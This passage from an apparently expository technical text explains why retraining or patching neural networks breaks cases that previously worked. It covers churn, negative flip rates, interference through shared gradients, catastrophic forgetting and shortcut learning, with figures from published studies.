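Teams also replace a network with a generally better one, without aiming at any particular failure. Yan and colleagues measured how often this breaks cases that worked, using ImageNet, in 2020. Replacing ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but 4.89% of all images went from right to wrong. Replacing ResNet-18 with DenseNet-161, another large network, cut the error rate to 22.9%, and 4.03% of all images went from right to wrong.

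Xie, Lai and colleagues found the same in language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). They replaced BERT-base, an early language model, with newer or larger models on tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. On that task, BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 points but had an NFR of 2.82%, eight times the gain. Across four tasks, its NFR ranged from 2.82% to 5.88%. Switching to ALBERT, which has a different architecture, gave an NFR of 10.74% on one of them.

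More recent figures come from Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared successive versions of four families of openly available chatbots (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma) on six benchmarks. In one example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. The flip rates below are shares of the old model's correct answers:

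| Benchmark | Lowest flip rate in five updates | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, graduate science) | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, but it got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. That is a negative flip rate (NFR) of 12.2% over all 3,000 questions. An update of Mistral raised accuracy on MATH by 1.8 points but lost 248 of the 449 answers that had been correct, or 55.2%.

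Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that guesses again will lose about three quarters of its lucky answers, so a high flip rate there may have little to do with lost knowledge. The models are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the newest dates from April 2025. Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's step-by-step thinking mode.

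They mainly asked whether a team could predict which answers an update will break. They tried signals such as the new model's confidence and how much the two versions' probabilities differ. They scored each signal by how often it ranks a random broken answer as riskier than a random unbroken one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, but only on questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which a team rarely has for live requests, it scored 0.59 to 0.63. Differences in probability were more often useful for code and harder mathematics, though not for every update. No signal was best across all tasks or all updates.

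Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In three test cases, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The gain was on HumanEval, where 1.8 points is three problems out of 164. They chose the signal used to rank risk after seeing the results.

### How much of the damage is churn?

Because of churn, retraining can break some cases even without a fix. To tell whether its new data broke cases, a team needs to know how many would have broken anyway. It can estimate this by retraining in the same way without the fix and counting the negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the retrained one gets wrong.

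Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same ImageNet data, and the two networks had almost the same error rate, 30.24% and 30.29%. The negative flip rate (NFR), the share of test images that the first network got right and the second got wrong, was 6.44%, or about 3,200 of the 50,000 images. If the team had added a few hundred photographs of cyclists before the second run, it could easily have blamed those photographs for all 3,200 new errors.

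This is more than the 4.89% from upgrading to ResNet-50, so subtracting one rate from the other would make it look as if the upgrade prevented regressions. The comparison works only if the control and the new network are about equally accurate, or if the rates are adjusted for accuracy. The relative NFR is adjusted this way, and it was 30% for the plain retraining and 27% for the upgrade. By this measure too, churn alone could account for the flips.

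Xie and colleagues have the same control for language. They fine-tuned BERT-base again with another random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run) and averaged over five seeds:

| Task | NFR, same model with a new seed | NFR, upgrade to BERT-large | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 3.36% | 3.16% | −0.20 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 4.17% | 5.88% | +1.71 |
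| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 2.32% | 2.82% | +0.50 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 3.56% | 3.95% | +0.39 |

On all four tasks, changing only the seed causes most of the flips that the upgrade causes. The largest difference, on MRPC, is about seven sentence pairs in a test set of roughly 400. But ALBERT's flip rate on the grammar task, 10.74%, is three times the churn from a new seed. Its accuracy there also fell by 6.33 points, which churn between equally good models cannot explain.

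Starting from the old weights does not remove the problem. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned old networks on enlarged datasets and still found negative flips. The right control for fine-tuning is to continue training the old network on its original data for the same number of steps.

You and colleagues had no such control, so it is unknown how many of HUDD's 659 broken inputs were due to the failure data. They repeated each fix three times, and HUDD's NFR on CIFAR10S varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. That consistency does not rule out churn, which can break a similar number of inputs each time, even if the inputs differ. HUDD's NFR was 6.59% on a ResNet-18, close to the 6.44% that Yan and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 with no fix. The datasets and training procedures differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

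The objection is weaker against methods that edit a few weights of an existing network, because leaving the network alone would change none of its predictions. The edit therefore caused all 368 failures that I-REPAIR introduced on CIFAR10, although another run might have broken different inputs.

The experiment by De Schamphelaere and colleagues also lacks a control. The model writes different texts each time, so some features would pass on one occasion and fail on another without any training. This variation could explain many of the 26 repairs but not the damage. It would move features in both directions and leave the number of failing features about the same, but that number rose from 231 to 509.

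For the chatbot updates, Sheng and Lu made each model always choose its most probable next word, so the same model gives the same answer every time. This removes randomness in generating answers but not in training. Controlling for that would require a second training run of the same version, which normally only the developer could provide. Their flip rates are a fair measure of what users would notice, but we can't tell from them how much of the flipping came from changes between versions rather than from randomness in training.

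Churn is hard to measure on a small test set. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) measured it on three random splits into training and test data, with ten training runs on each, and the amount varied between splits. Comparisons between two methods varied less when both were tested on the same examples. Bagging, which trains several models on random resamplings of the data and combines their answers, reduced churn on every split. Combining models that differ only in their random seed did not reduce it consistently.

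Yan and colleagues had more success with different seeds. When they replaced each single ResNet-18 with a group of 16, the NFR fell from 6.44% to 1.70%. The two results may be compatible. Both of their groups learned from the same data and differed only in their seeds, and averaging over seeds removes much of that variation. Averaging may be less effective against variation caused by changes in the data, such as adding new examples in a patch.

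Losing a correct answer is just as bad for the user whether the fix or churn caused it, but the team needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Suppose the team in the cyclist example trains five networks with the new night-time cyclist photographs and five without them. If all five patched networks miss a certain pedestrian with an umbrella and all five controls detect her, the new photographs very probably caused the misses, and the team should change them or add more photographs of pedestrians. If two networks in each group miss her, removing the new photographs would not help, because she was already a borderline case.

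## Why does training on one case change the answers to others?

The cause is interference through shared weights. For a single small training step, its size and direction follow directly from the learning rule.

### The effect of one small step

Take a network that outputs a single score f(x) for an input x, such as a score for how likely a photograph is to show a cyclist. Let d(x) be the loss derivative, which is how fast the loss grows as the score rises. It is negative when the score is too low, positive when it is too high and zero when it is right. Let g(x) be the output gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the score grows as that weight rises. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the loss is d(x) × g(x), so one training step on x makes this change:

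change in weights = −η × d(x) × g(x)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate. To find the effect on another input x′, multiply the change in each weight by that weight's influence on the score for x′, and add up the results:

change in f(x′) ≈ −η × [g(x′) · g(x)] × d(x)

The dot is an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists. It is large and positive when both scores depend on the same weights in the same way. It is zero when they depend on different weights, or when the positive and negative products cancel, and then training on x doesn't change f(x′). Training on x also has no effect if d(x) is zero, because the network already gets x right. Otherwise f(x′) changes, which helps or harms depending on the direction it needed to move.

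Suppose the network reports a cyclist whenever the score exceeds 0.5, and a team trains it on a night-time cyclist who scores 0.2 instead of 1. With the loss ½ × (score − correct value)², d(x) is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If the learning rate is 0.1, each score rises by 0.08 times its inner product with the trained photograph. With some invented inner products, the step does this:

| Photograph | Inner product | Correct value | Score before | Score after |
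|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist at night (trained) | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Another cyclist at night | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Post box at night | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Empty street by day | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The step corrected the network's answer for a second cyclist who was not in the training data, but it also caused a false alarm on a post box. Both changes came from the same inner-product term. If the inner products with all other photographs were zero, the step would break nothing, but it would correct the answer for only the one photograph.

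The inner product is the same in both directions, so correcting the post box also affects the cyclist. The post box now scores 0.54 when it should score 0, so a training step on it changes the first cyclist's score by −0.1 × 3 × 0.54 ≈ −0.16, from 0.60 to 0.44, and the network misses him again. The 2025 paper *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* proves a similar symmetry for models that generate text.

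Language models have many outputs, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a version of the equation that Ren and Sutherland derived in 2024:

change in log-probabilities at x′ = −η × A × K × G + a remainder that grows with η²

G lists the loss derivatives at x, one for each possible output. K is a table of inner products, one for each pair of an output at x′ and an output at x. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, making one word more likely makes others less likely.

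### Three cases and two weights

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what can happen when a team makes one fix after another. It has two inputs and two weights:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

The output gradient of this model is its input, (x₁, x₂), so the first-order equation is exact. The weights start at (1, 0), and the team cares about three cases. Case A has input (1, 1) and should give 0, case B has input (1, 0) and should give 1, and case C has input (0, 1) and should give 0. At the start, the model gets only A wrong.

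The team corrects one case at a time and always makes the smallest weight change that gives the exact answer:

new weights = old weights + (correct value − output) ÷ (x · x) × x

For A, the output is 1 and x · x is 2, so the team subtracts 0.5 from both weights. This breaks B and C. It then corrects those two:

| Step | Weights | Output on A (should be 0) | Output on B (should be 1) | Output on C (should be 0) |
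|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct A | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct B | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Correct C | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three fixes corrected its intended case, but together they returned the model to where it started, so the team could repeat them forever without making progress. Correcting B doesn't change the answer to C, or the reverse, because the inner product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. But A has an inner product of 1 with both, so each of those corrections undoes half of the fix to A.

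If the team's regression set contains only A and B, alternating fixes do work for those two cases. After each correction of B, the error on A is half what it was a round earlier, and the weights approach (1, −1), which gives the right answer on both. The team would see steady progress while the output on C, which was right at the start, drifts from 0 to −1.

No pair of weights gives the exact answers for all three cases. B requires w₁ = 1 and C requires w₂ = 0, which makes the output on A equal to 1. The input of A is the sum of the inputs of B and C, so this model's output on A is always the sum of its outputs on B and C, no matter how much data it is trained on.

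Training on all three cases together can still find a better compromise than fixing them one at a time. Minimising the total squared error gives the weights (⅔, −⅓) and the outputs ⅓, ⅔ and −⅓, so every case is off by a third. If the team only needs B's output to be above 0.5 and the others below it, all three cases are now right. The one-case fixes never reach these weights because each fix moves one output exactly to its target, even when that makes the others worse.

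The team has to change the architecture to get exact answers. Adding the product x₁ × x₂ as a third feature turns the inputs into (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the weights (1, 0, −1) give the right output on all three. An extra weight alone would not be enough. If the third feature were the sum x₁ + x₂, A would still equal B plus C, and the model would have the same problem.

One-case fixes now also make progress, but slowly. Starting from (1, 0, 0), a round of corrections to A, B and C leaves the output on A at ⅔ instead of 1. Each further round removes another third of the error, so after ten rounds it is below 0.02. Correcting A still breaks B and C every time, but by less. Changing only the third weight would fix A in one step without affecting B or C, because their third feature is zero.

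Even then, the three cases don't determine which rule the model should follow. If the third feature is instead 1 for every input, the model can also fit all three cases exactly, with the weights (0, −1, 1). But on the input (0, 0) this model gives 1, while the model with the product gives 0.

### When alternating fixes settle down

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the general theory of such fixes for linear models. Its example application is a pedestrian detector that engineers train in one country and then train further in the next. Each task is a set of cases, and the model trains on the current task until it fits those cases perfectly. In a linear model, gradient descent finds the weights that fit the task and are closest to the old ones, which is the smallest-change rule from the three-case example.

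Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, and it depends on the angles between the tasks. When each task is a single case, the angle is the one between the two inputs. At 90° the inner product is zero and the fixes don't affect each other. At 0° the inputs point in the same direction, and a fix for one also works for the other, because the researchers assume that some set of weights fits every task. They proved that at any angle in between, training on the second task increases the error on the first for some sets of correct answers.

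For two tasks at an angle θ, trained alternately for n rounds, the largest possible forgetting is

½ × (cos² θ)^(2n − 1) × (1 − cos² θ)

This gives the following values, on a scale where complete forgetting would be 1:

| Angle | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 45° | 0.125 | less than 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.015 | practically 0 |

A and B in the example are at 45°, the worst angle for a single round. After many rounds, nearly parallel cases are worse. Fixing one does little damage to the other, but it also moves the weights only slightly closer to values that suit both. So two almost identical inputs that need different answers can leave a small error that lasts for a very long time.

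Evron and colleagues constructed long sequences of tasks in which a model that trains on each task only once ends up forgetting almost everything. If the model keeps returning to all the tasks, in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting always falls towards zero, provided that some set of weights fits every task. In the example with three cases and two weights, no set of weights fits all three cases, which is why their cycle never ends. A team that repairs each new failure and never retrains on the earlier ones is training on each task only once, so it has no guarantee that forgetting will fall.

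The theory covers linear models and extends to deep networks only when the output gradients stay almost fixed during training. Real fine-tuning also stops well short of a perfect fit in many cases, which would limit both the fix and the damage to other cases.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this effect in a small network in 1989. They first trained it on 17 addition facts involving the number one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 corresponding facts involving the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten rounds, and to zero after 15.

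The name "catastrophic" distinguishes this from the slow forgetting that psychologists see in people who learn a second list of words. McCloskey and Cohen also tried adding units, lowering the learning rate and freezing some weights, but none of these reduced the damage enough. In a companion experiment on word pairs, the network easily learned both lists when it trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both, but it lost the first list when it trained on the second alone.

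French traced the damage to overlap between the network's internal responses to old and new inputs. In the last layer, the first-order equation leads to the same conclusion. If a(x) is the list of how strongly each unit responds to x, and the score is a weighted sum of these responses, then the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is a(x) itself. That layer's contribution to the inner product is

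a₁(x) × a₁(x′) + a₂(x) × a₂(x′) + …

A unit contributes only if it responds to both inputs. French trained the network so that few units responded strongly to any one input. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns to learn, but it also made the network generalise less well to new examples. We would expect this poorer generalisation from the example of the cyclist and the post box, since less of the repair carries over when there is less overlap.

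A network that gives wrong answers after retraining may still contain the information it needs to give the right ones. Some of the early networks relearned their old material much faster than they had first learned it. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) tested this on image classifiers that had forgotten one task while training on another. For two of the architectures, a linear model trained on the network's internal responses after forgetting came within about one percentage point of the original accuracy. These linear models reached 76–80%, while control models trained on a random transformation reached only 42–54%. Much of what the old task needed was still in the network, but the output layer no longer used it correctly.

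Language models seem to lose less in ordinary fine-tuning than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. The studies listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) include drops of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. One of these studies concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes which task the model infers from a prompt, and does not erase the ability. That would make an old behaviour easier to restore, though users still get the wrong answer until the team restores it.

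### Measuring the conflict in language models

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) checked whether the inner product predicts which answers a language model loses. They tested five models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on four multiple-choice benchmarks, and then trained each model on the questions it had got wrong. The 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 learned to answer 114 of the MMLU questions it had failed, but lost 126 that it had answered correctly, a net loss of 12.

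Yang and colleagues used the loss version of the equation, in which the loss gradient of a case is d(x) × g(x). One training step changes the loss on another case by about −η times the inner product of the two loss gradients, so a negative product means that the step raises the other case's loss. For each question that a model had answered correctly, they computed the inner product of its loss gradient with the gradient of the training questions. Among the questions with negative products, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero.

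On MMLU, the 3-billion-weight Qwen model forgot 118 questions in the most negative third, or 38%, and none in the other. Models also forgot far more questions in the most negative third in nearly all of the other 19 combinations of model and benchmark. The one clear exception was a Llama model on medical questions, where the counts were 32 and 28.

This supports the equation fairly strongly, but the comparison mixes two causes. The loss gradient is large when the model has low confidence in its answer, because d(x) is then far from zero. A strongly negative product can therefore mean that a question shares many weights with the training questions, or that the model only just got it right before. Borderline answers are easy to lose for any reason, including churn. Comparing questions that the model had answered with equal confidence would separate these causes.

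Yang and colleagues also split the product into the contributions of individual weights. On MMLU, 50.6% of the weights in the 3-billion-weight Qwen model had a negative contribution, meaning that training pushed them in a direction that was bad for the old answers. Two unrelated gradients would also disagree on about half of the weights, so that share means little. The totals are more informative, because the negative contributions added up to −2,979 and the positive ones to only +1,626, which leaves −1,353. Harmful and helpful changes occur all over the network, and the damage comes from the difference between two large sums, so nobody could find it by looking for a few bad weights.

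### Do neurons mix unrelated things?

Interference between related inputs is easy to understand, because a cyclist and a post box look alike at night. Researchers long worried that unrelated inputs could also interfere with each other in language models. A neuron, one of the units in a network's layers, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If that were common, fixing an answer about cars could damage an answer about cats for no reason a person could guess.

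Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are less mixed than this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons divide up a model's computation as sparsely as the artificial features researchers had trained to replace them. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

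Cammarata thinks related things come to share a neuron because the neuron's role grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs at any moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in the selectively activated parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, although some combined unrelated roles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them respond. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts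 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

If these findings hold up, some interference should be milder. In the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, the model kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each word fragment. If two inputs used independent sets of this size, they would share about 25 neurons (320 × 320 ÷ 4,096), so a fix for one would change few of the neurons that respond strongly to the other. Neurons that respond weakly hardly affect the output, but there are many of them, and training changes their weights too.

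The figure may also be favourable to the argument because it comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons. At 21.5%, two independent inputs would share more than a fifth of the neurons each needs.

A neuron with one clear function can still cause interference between related inputs. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" to the output, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. By their standard this neuron is clean, since it contributes the same concept both times. But if training the model to stop answering "John" to some question about passwords weakened this neuron's output, the neuron would also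 contribute less to the correct answer about the Gospel.

The three-case model is an extreme example of this. Its first weight handles only x₁ and its second only x₂, yet fixing one case keeps breaking another, because A uses both inputs and needs a different answer from the one their sum gives.

Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A fix would then rely largely on neurons that other answers depend on. Readable neurons could help a team guess which answers those are. For a fix involving the "John" neuron, the team could add questions about other Johns to the regression set before training. The guess would be incomplete, because the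 inner product includes all the weights, including those in the attention layers, which move information between words.

### Where the one-step account fails

The equation describes one small step, but a fix usually takes hundreds or thousands of them, and the small errors from each step can add up. The inner products also change as the weights do, though they stay nearly fixed in very wide networks with small learning rates, according to the 2025 paper that proved the symmetry. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also found them relatively stable in a digit classifier. That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about any particular answer in a large model.

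Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of the approach. They protected 64 facts in each language model and fine-tuned the model on other facts with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones. For each protected fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero. They made small changes to the weights, replayed the training to measure the effects, and used these measurements to predict the effects of other small changes.

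For small weight changes, the predictions correlated closely with the measured changes in margin (0.974 to 0.998) in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. But when Su and Zhang used the same approach to predict which facts a model would forget, all five of their preregistered predictions failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had checked. By the time an answer flips, the weights are far outside the range where the equation is known to be accurate.

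The optimizer also matters. When Su and Zhang used plain gradient descent on small batches, the effects stayed proportional to the size of the change for all 40 steps. With Adam, a very common optimizer, the effects stopped being proportional after about ten steps. Adam sets each weight's step size from that weight's recent gradients, so the simple inner product no longer correctly describes even a single update.

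Su and Zhang then tried the more modest task of calculating an upper limit on the probability that a model would forget each fact, rather than predicting which facts it would forget. A simplified version of the limit, which assumed that the influence of each training step on a fact stayed constant during the run, failed in 14 of 112 test conditions. A fuller version held in all 112. It subtracts from the fact's margin an allowance for how much that influence changes, and gives no guarantee if nothing is left.

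The simplified limit failed on 34 facts, and for all of them the allowance was at least as large as the margin. On these facts, the margins varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times the amount the equation predicted. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, and their later confirmatory tests produced only three more failures, so the pattern needs further checking. Most facts with such a large allowance survived anyway, so the lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to expect damage.

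A team could in principle use the method to decide which old answers to retest after a fix. But the computation needed for the measurements grows with the square of the number of training steps, so checking a 4,000-step run would take about 10,000 times as much as checking one of Su and Zhang's 40-step runs. Training the model and testing it would almost always take less computation.

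## Why does removing one wrong rule bring out another?

Retraining a network from scratch on all the old data plus the new can avoid forgetting, but the fix may still replace one wrong rule with another. This can happen whenever several rules fit the training data, even without interference between weight updates, because a patch that rules out one of them leaves the others available.

### Several rules can fit the same examples

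In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the objects were in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes.

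At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on the object's shape, one on its position, and one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures favours shape over the other two. A shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, also works on test data from the same source as the training data, so an ordinary test score can't reveal it.

Suppose a team patches this network by adding training images with stars and moons in every position. Position no longer predicts the answer, but the number of white pixels still does. If the team then varies the sizes too, the network may use some other difference that nobody has thought to vary. The team could instead switch to a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position. That network could not learn the position rule, but it could still count white pixels.

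D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently on other data. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's ordinary score gave little indication of its score on the pixelated images. Two patched networks with the same test score may therefore have learned different rules, and which rules a network learns may depend on the random seed.

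D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong rule is the most accurate one on the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so training for accuracy favours a network that uses the marks. Removing such a shortcut lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary test data. In an underspecified problem, the network could use a better rule without losing accuracy, but nothing in the training data favours that rule.

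### Two cues in one photograph

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a network can use two shortcuts at once. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs, each with a car in the centre, another object to its right and a background. The network has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training set, 95% of cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a sedan, and 95% have a matching object, such as a cow for a truck. The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the photographs, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

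The test set contains every combination equally often, so Li and colleagues could measure how much accuracy drops when only the background is wrong, when only the object is wrong, and when both are. They then applied methods for removing shortcuts. Four of these need labels that state which type of background or object each training photograph contains. Group DRO gives more weight to the group of photographs with the highest loss. DI trains a separate output layer for each type of the labelled cue. SUBG discards photographs until the labelled groups are equally large, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data. When these methods received labels for only one of the two cues, the results were:

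| Method | Labelled cue | Accuracy on the usual mix | Change with wrong background | Change with wrong object | Change with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| DI | background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| SUBG | background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DFR | background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
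| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| DI | object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| SUBG | object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR | object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

Every method reduced the loss from the labelled cue but increased the loss from the other. When both cues were labelled, all four methods reduced both losses, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

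Guessing the labels didn't solve the problem. A method called JTT trains a first network briefly, treats its mistakes as photographs where the shortcut fails, and gives those photographs more weight when training a second network. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time. The second network did better on wrong backgrounds, where its accuracy dropped 8.1 points, but worse on wrong objects, where it dropped 13.3. After two passes, the first network's answers matched the background and the object about equally often, at around 71%, and the result reversed, with drops of 23.3 points on wrong backgrounds and 5.3 on wrong objects.

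Li and colleagues also tried general training tricks that don't target any shortcut. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training photograph into another, almost tripled the accuracy lost to wrong backgrounds, to 45.0 points. But they also count tiny increases as amplification, such as the rise from 15.3 points with standard training to 15.8 with another trick, Cutout. The standard training figure ranged from 14.6 to 15.4 depending on which labels they used to decide when to stop training, so such small differences mean little.

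### Does the other cue gain influence?

Li and colleagues conclude that reducing one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that in a simple linear model the losses can shift in this way even if the influence of the other cue stays the same. Each cue adds its strength to a total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The model is right when the total is above zero. With invented strengths of 3 for the car itself, 4 for the background and 2 for the object, the totals are:

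| Photograph | Both shortcuts in use | Object shortcut removed | Background shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong background | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Wrong object | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Both wrong | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Removing the object shortcut makes the model fail on cars with a wrong background, even though the background still counts for 4. The model had been right on those cars only because the object offset part of the background's error. In general, removing a cue breaks a case when the cue pointed to the right answer and the total before the removal was above zero but no larger than the cue's strength.

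Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls as a team removes more shortcuts from this model. In the table, the lowest total rises from −3 to −1 or 1. The team only has to remove enough shortcuts for the car itself to outweigh the rest, and the quickest way is to start with the strongest. In practice, the team may not know which shortcut is strongest. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and warn that removing an unknown shortcut may leave the model depending on a stronger one.

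The UrbanCars results fit this explanation quite well. When DI used background labels, accuracy on cars with a wrong object fell from 86.4% to 67.7% if the background was right, but rose from 28.4% to 69.5% if the background was wrong too. The average of the two rose from 57.4% to 68.6%, which is hard to explain if the network had come to rely more on objects. In seven of the eight combinations in the table, this average for cars with the unlabelled cue wrong rose, or fell by no more than about three points.

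The exception is SUBG with object labels, where average accuracy on wrong backgrounds fell from 55.4% to 31.8%. This network probably did come to rely more on backgrounds. SUBG discarded about 90% of the training photographs to balance the groups, so the network had far fewer examples from which to learn what the cars look like.

A widening gap still matters to users even if the other cue hasn't gained influence. In the usual mix, photographs with only the object wrong are 19 times as common as photographs with both cues wrong. DI's large gain on the rare group did not make up for its losses elsewhere, so accuracy on the usual mix fell by 2.9 points.

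Alavi tested the theory on deep networks trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four added marks, such as a coloured border. Each mark agreed with the right answer 95% of the time. After standard training, the networks were 99.2% accurate on similar photographs and 0% accurate on photographs with the worst combination of marks. When Alavi removed the influence of a mark that pointed to the right answer while another still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points. In a version with eight marks, removing the influence of four cut accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on photographs where only the other four were misleading.

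Accuracy fell by 8.5 points when Alavi removed the influence of the helpful marks from photographs whose misleading marks had already lost theirs. This contradicted the prediction that the answers would stay the same. Most of the drop came when he removed the influence of the last mark. Without the marks, the network could recognise the animals only about 73% of the time, and the helpful marks had been supplying the right answer in some of the other cases.

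In the version with eight marks, changing a single mark rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the network's score found all eight. So if a team swaps the background in some photographs and gets the same answers, the network may still be using the backgrounds.

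### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the names of carton factories or their contact people. Networks learned to associate the watermark with cartons. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has it, so the usual accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem.

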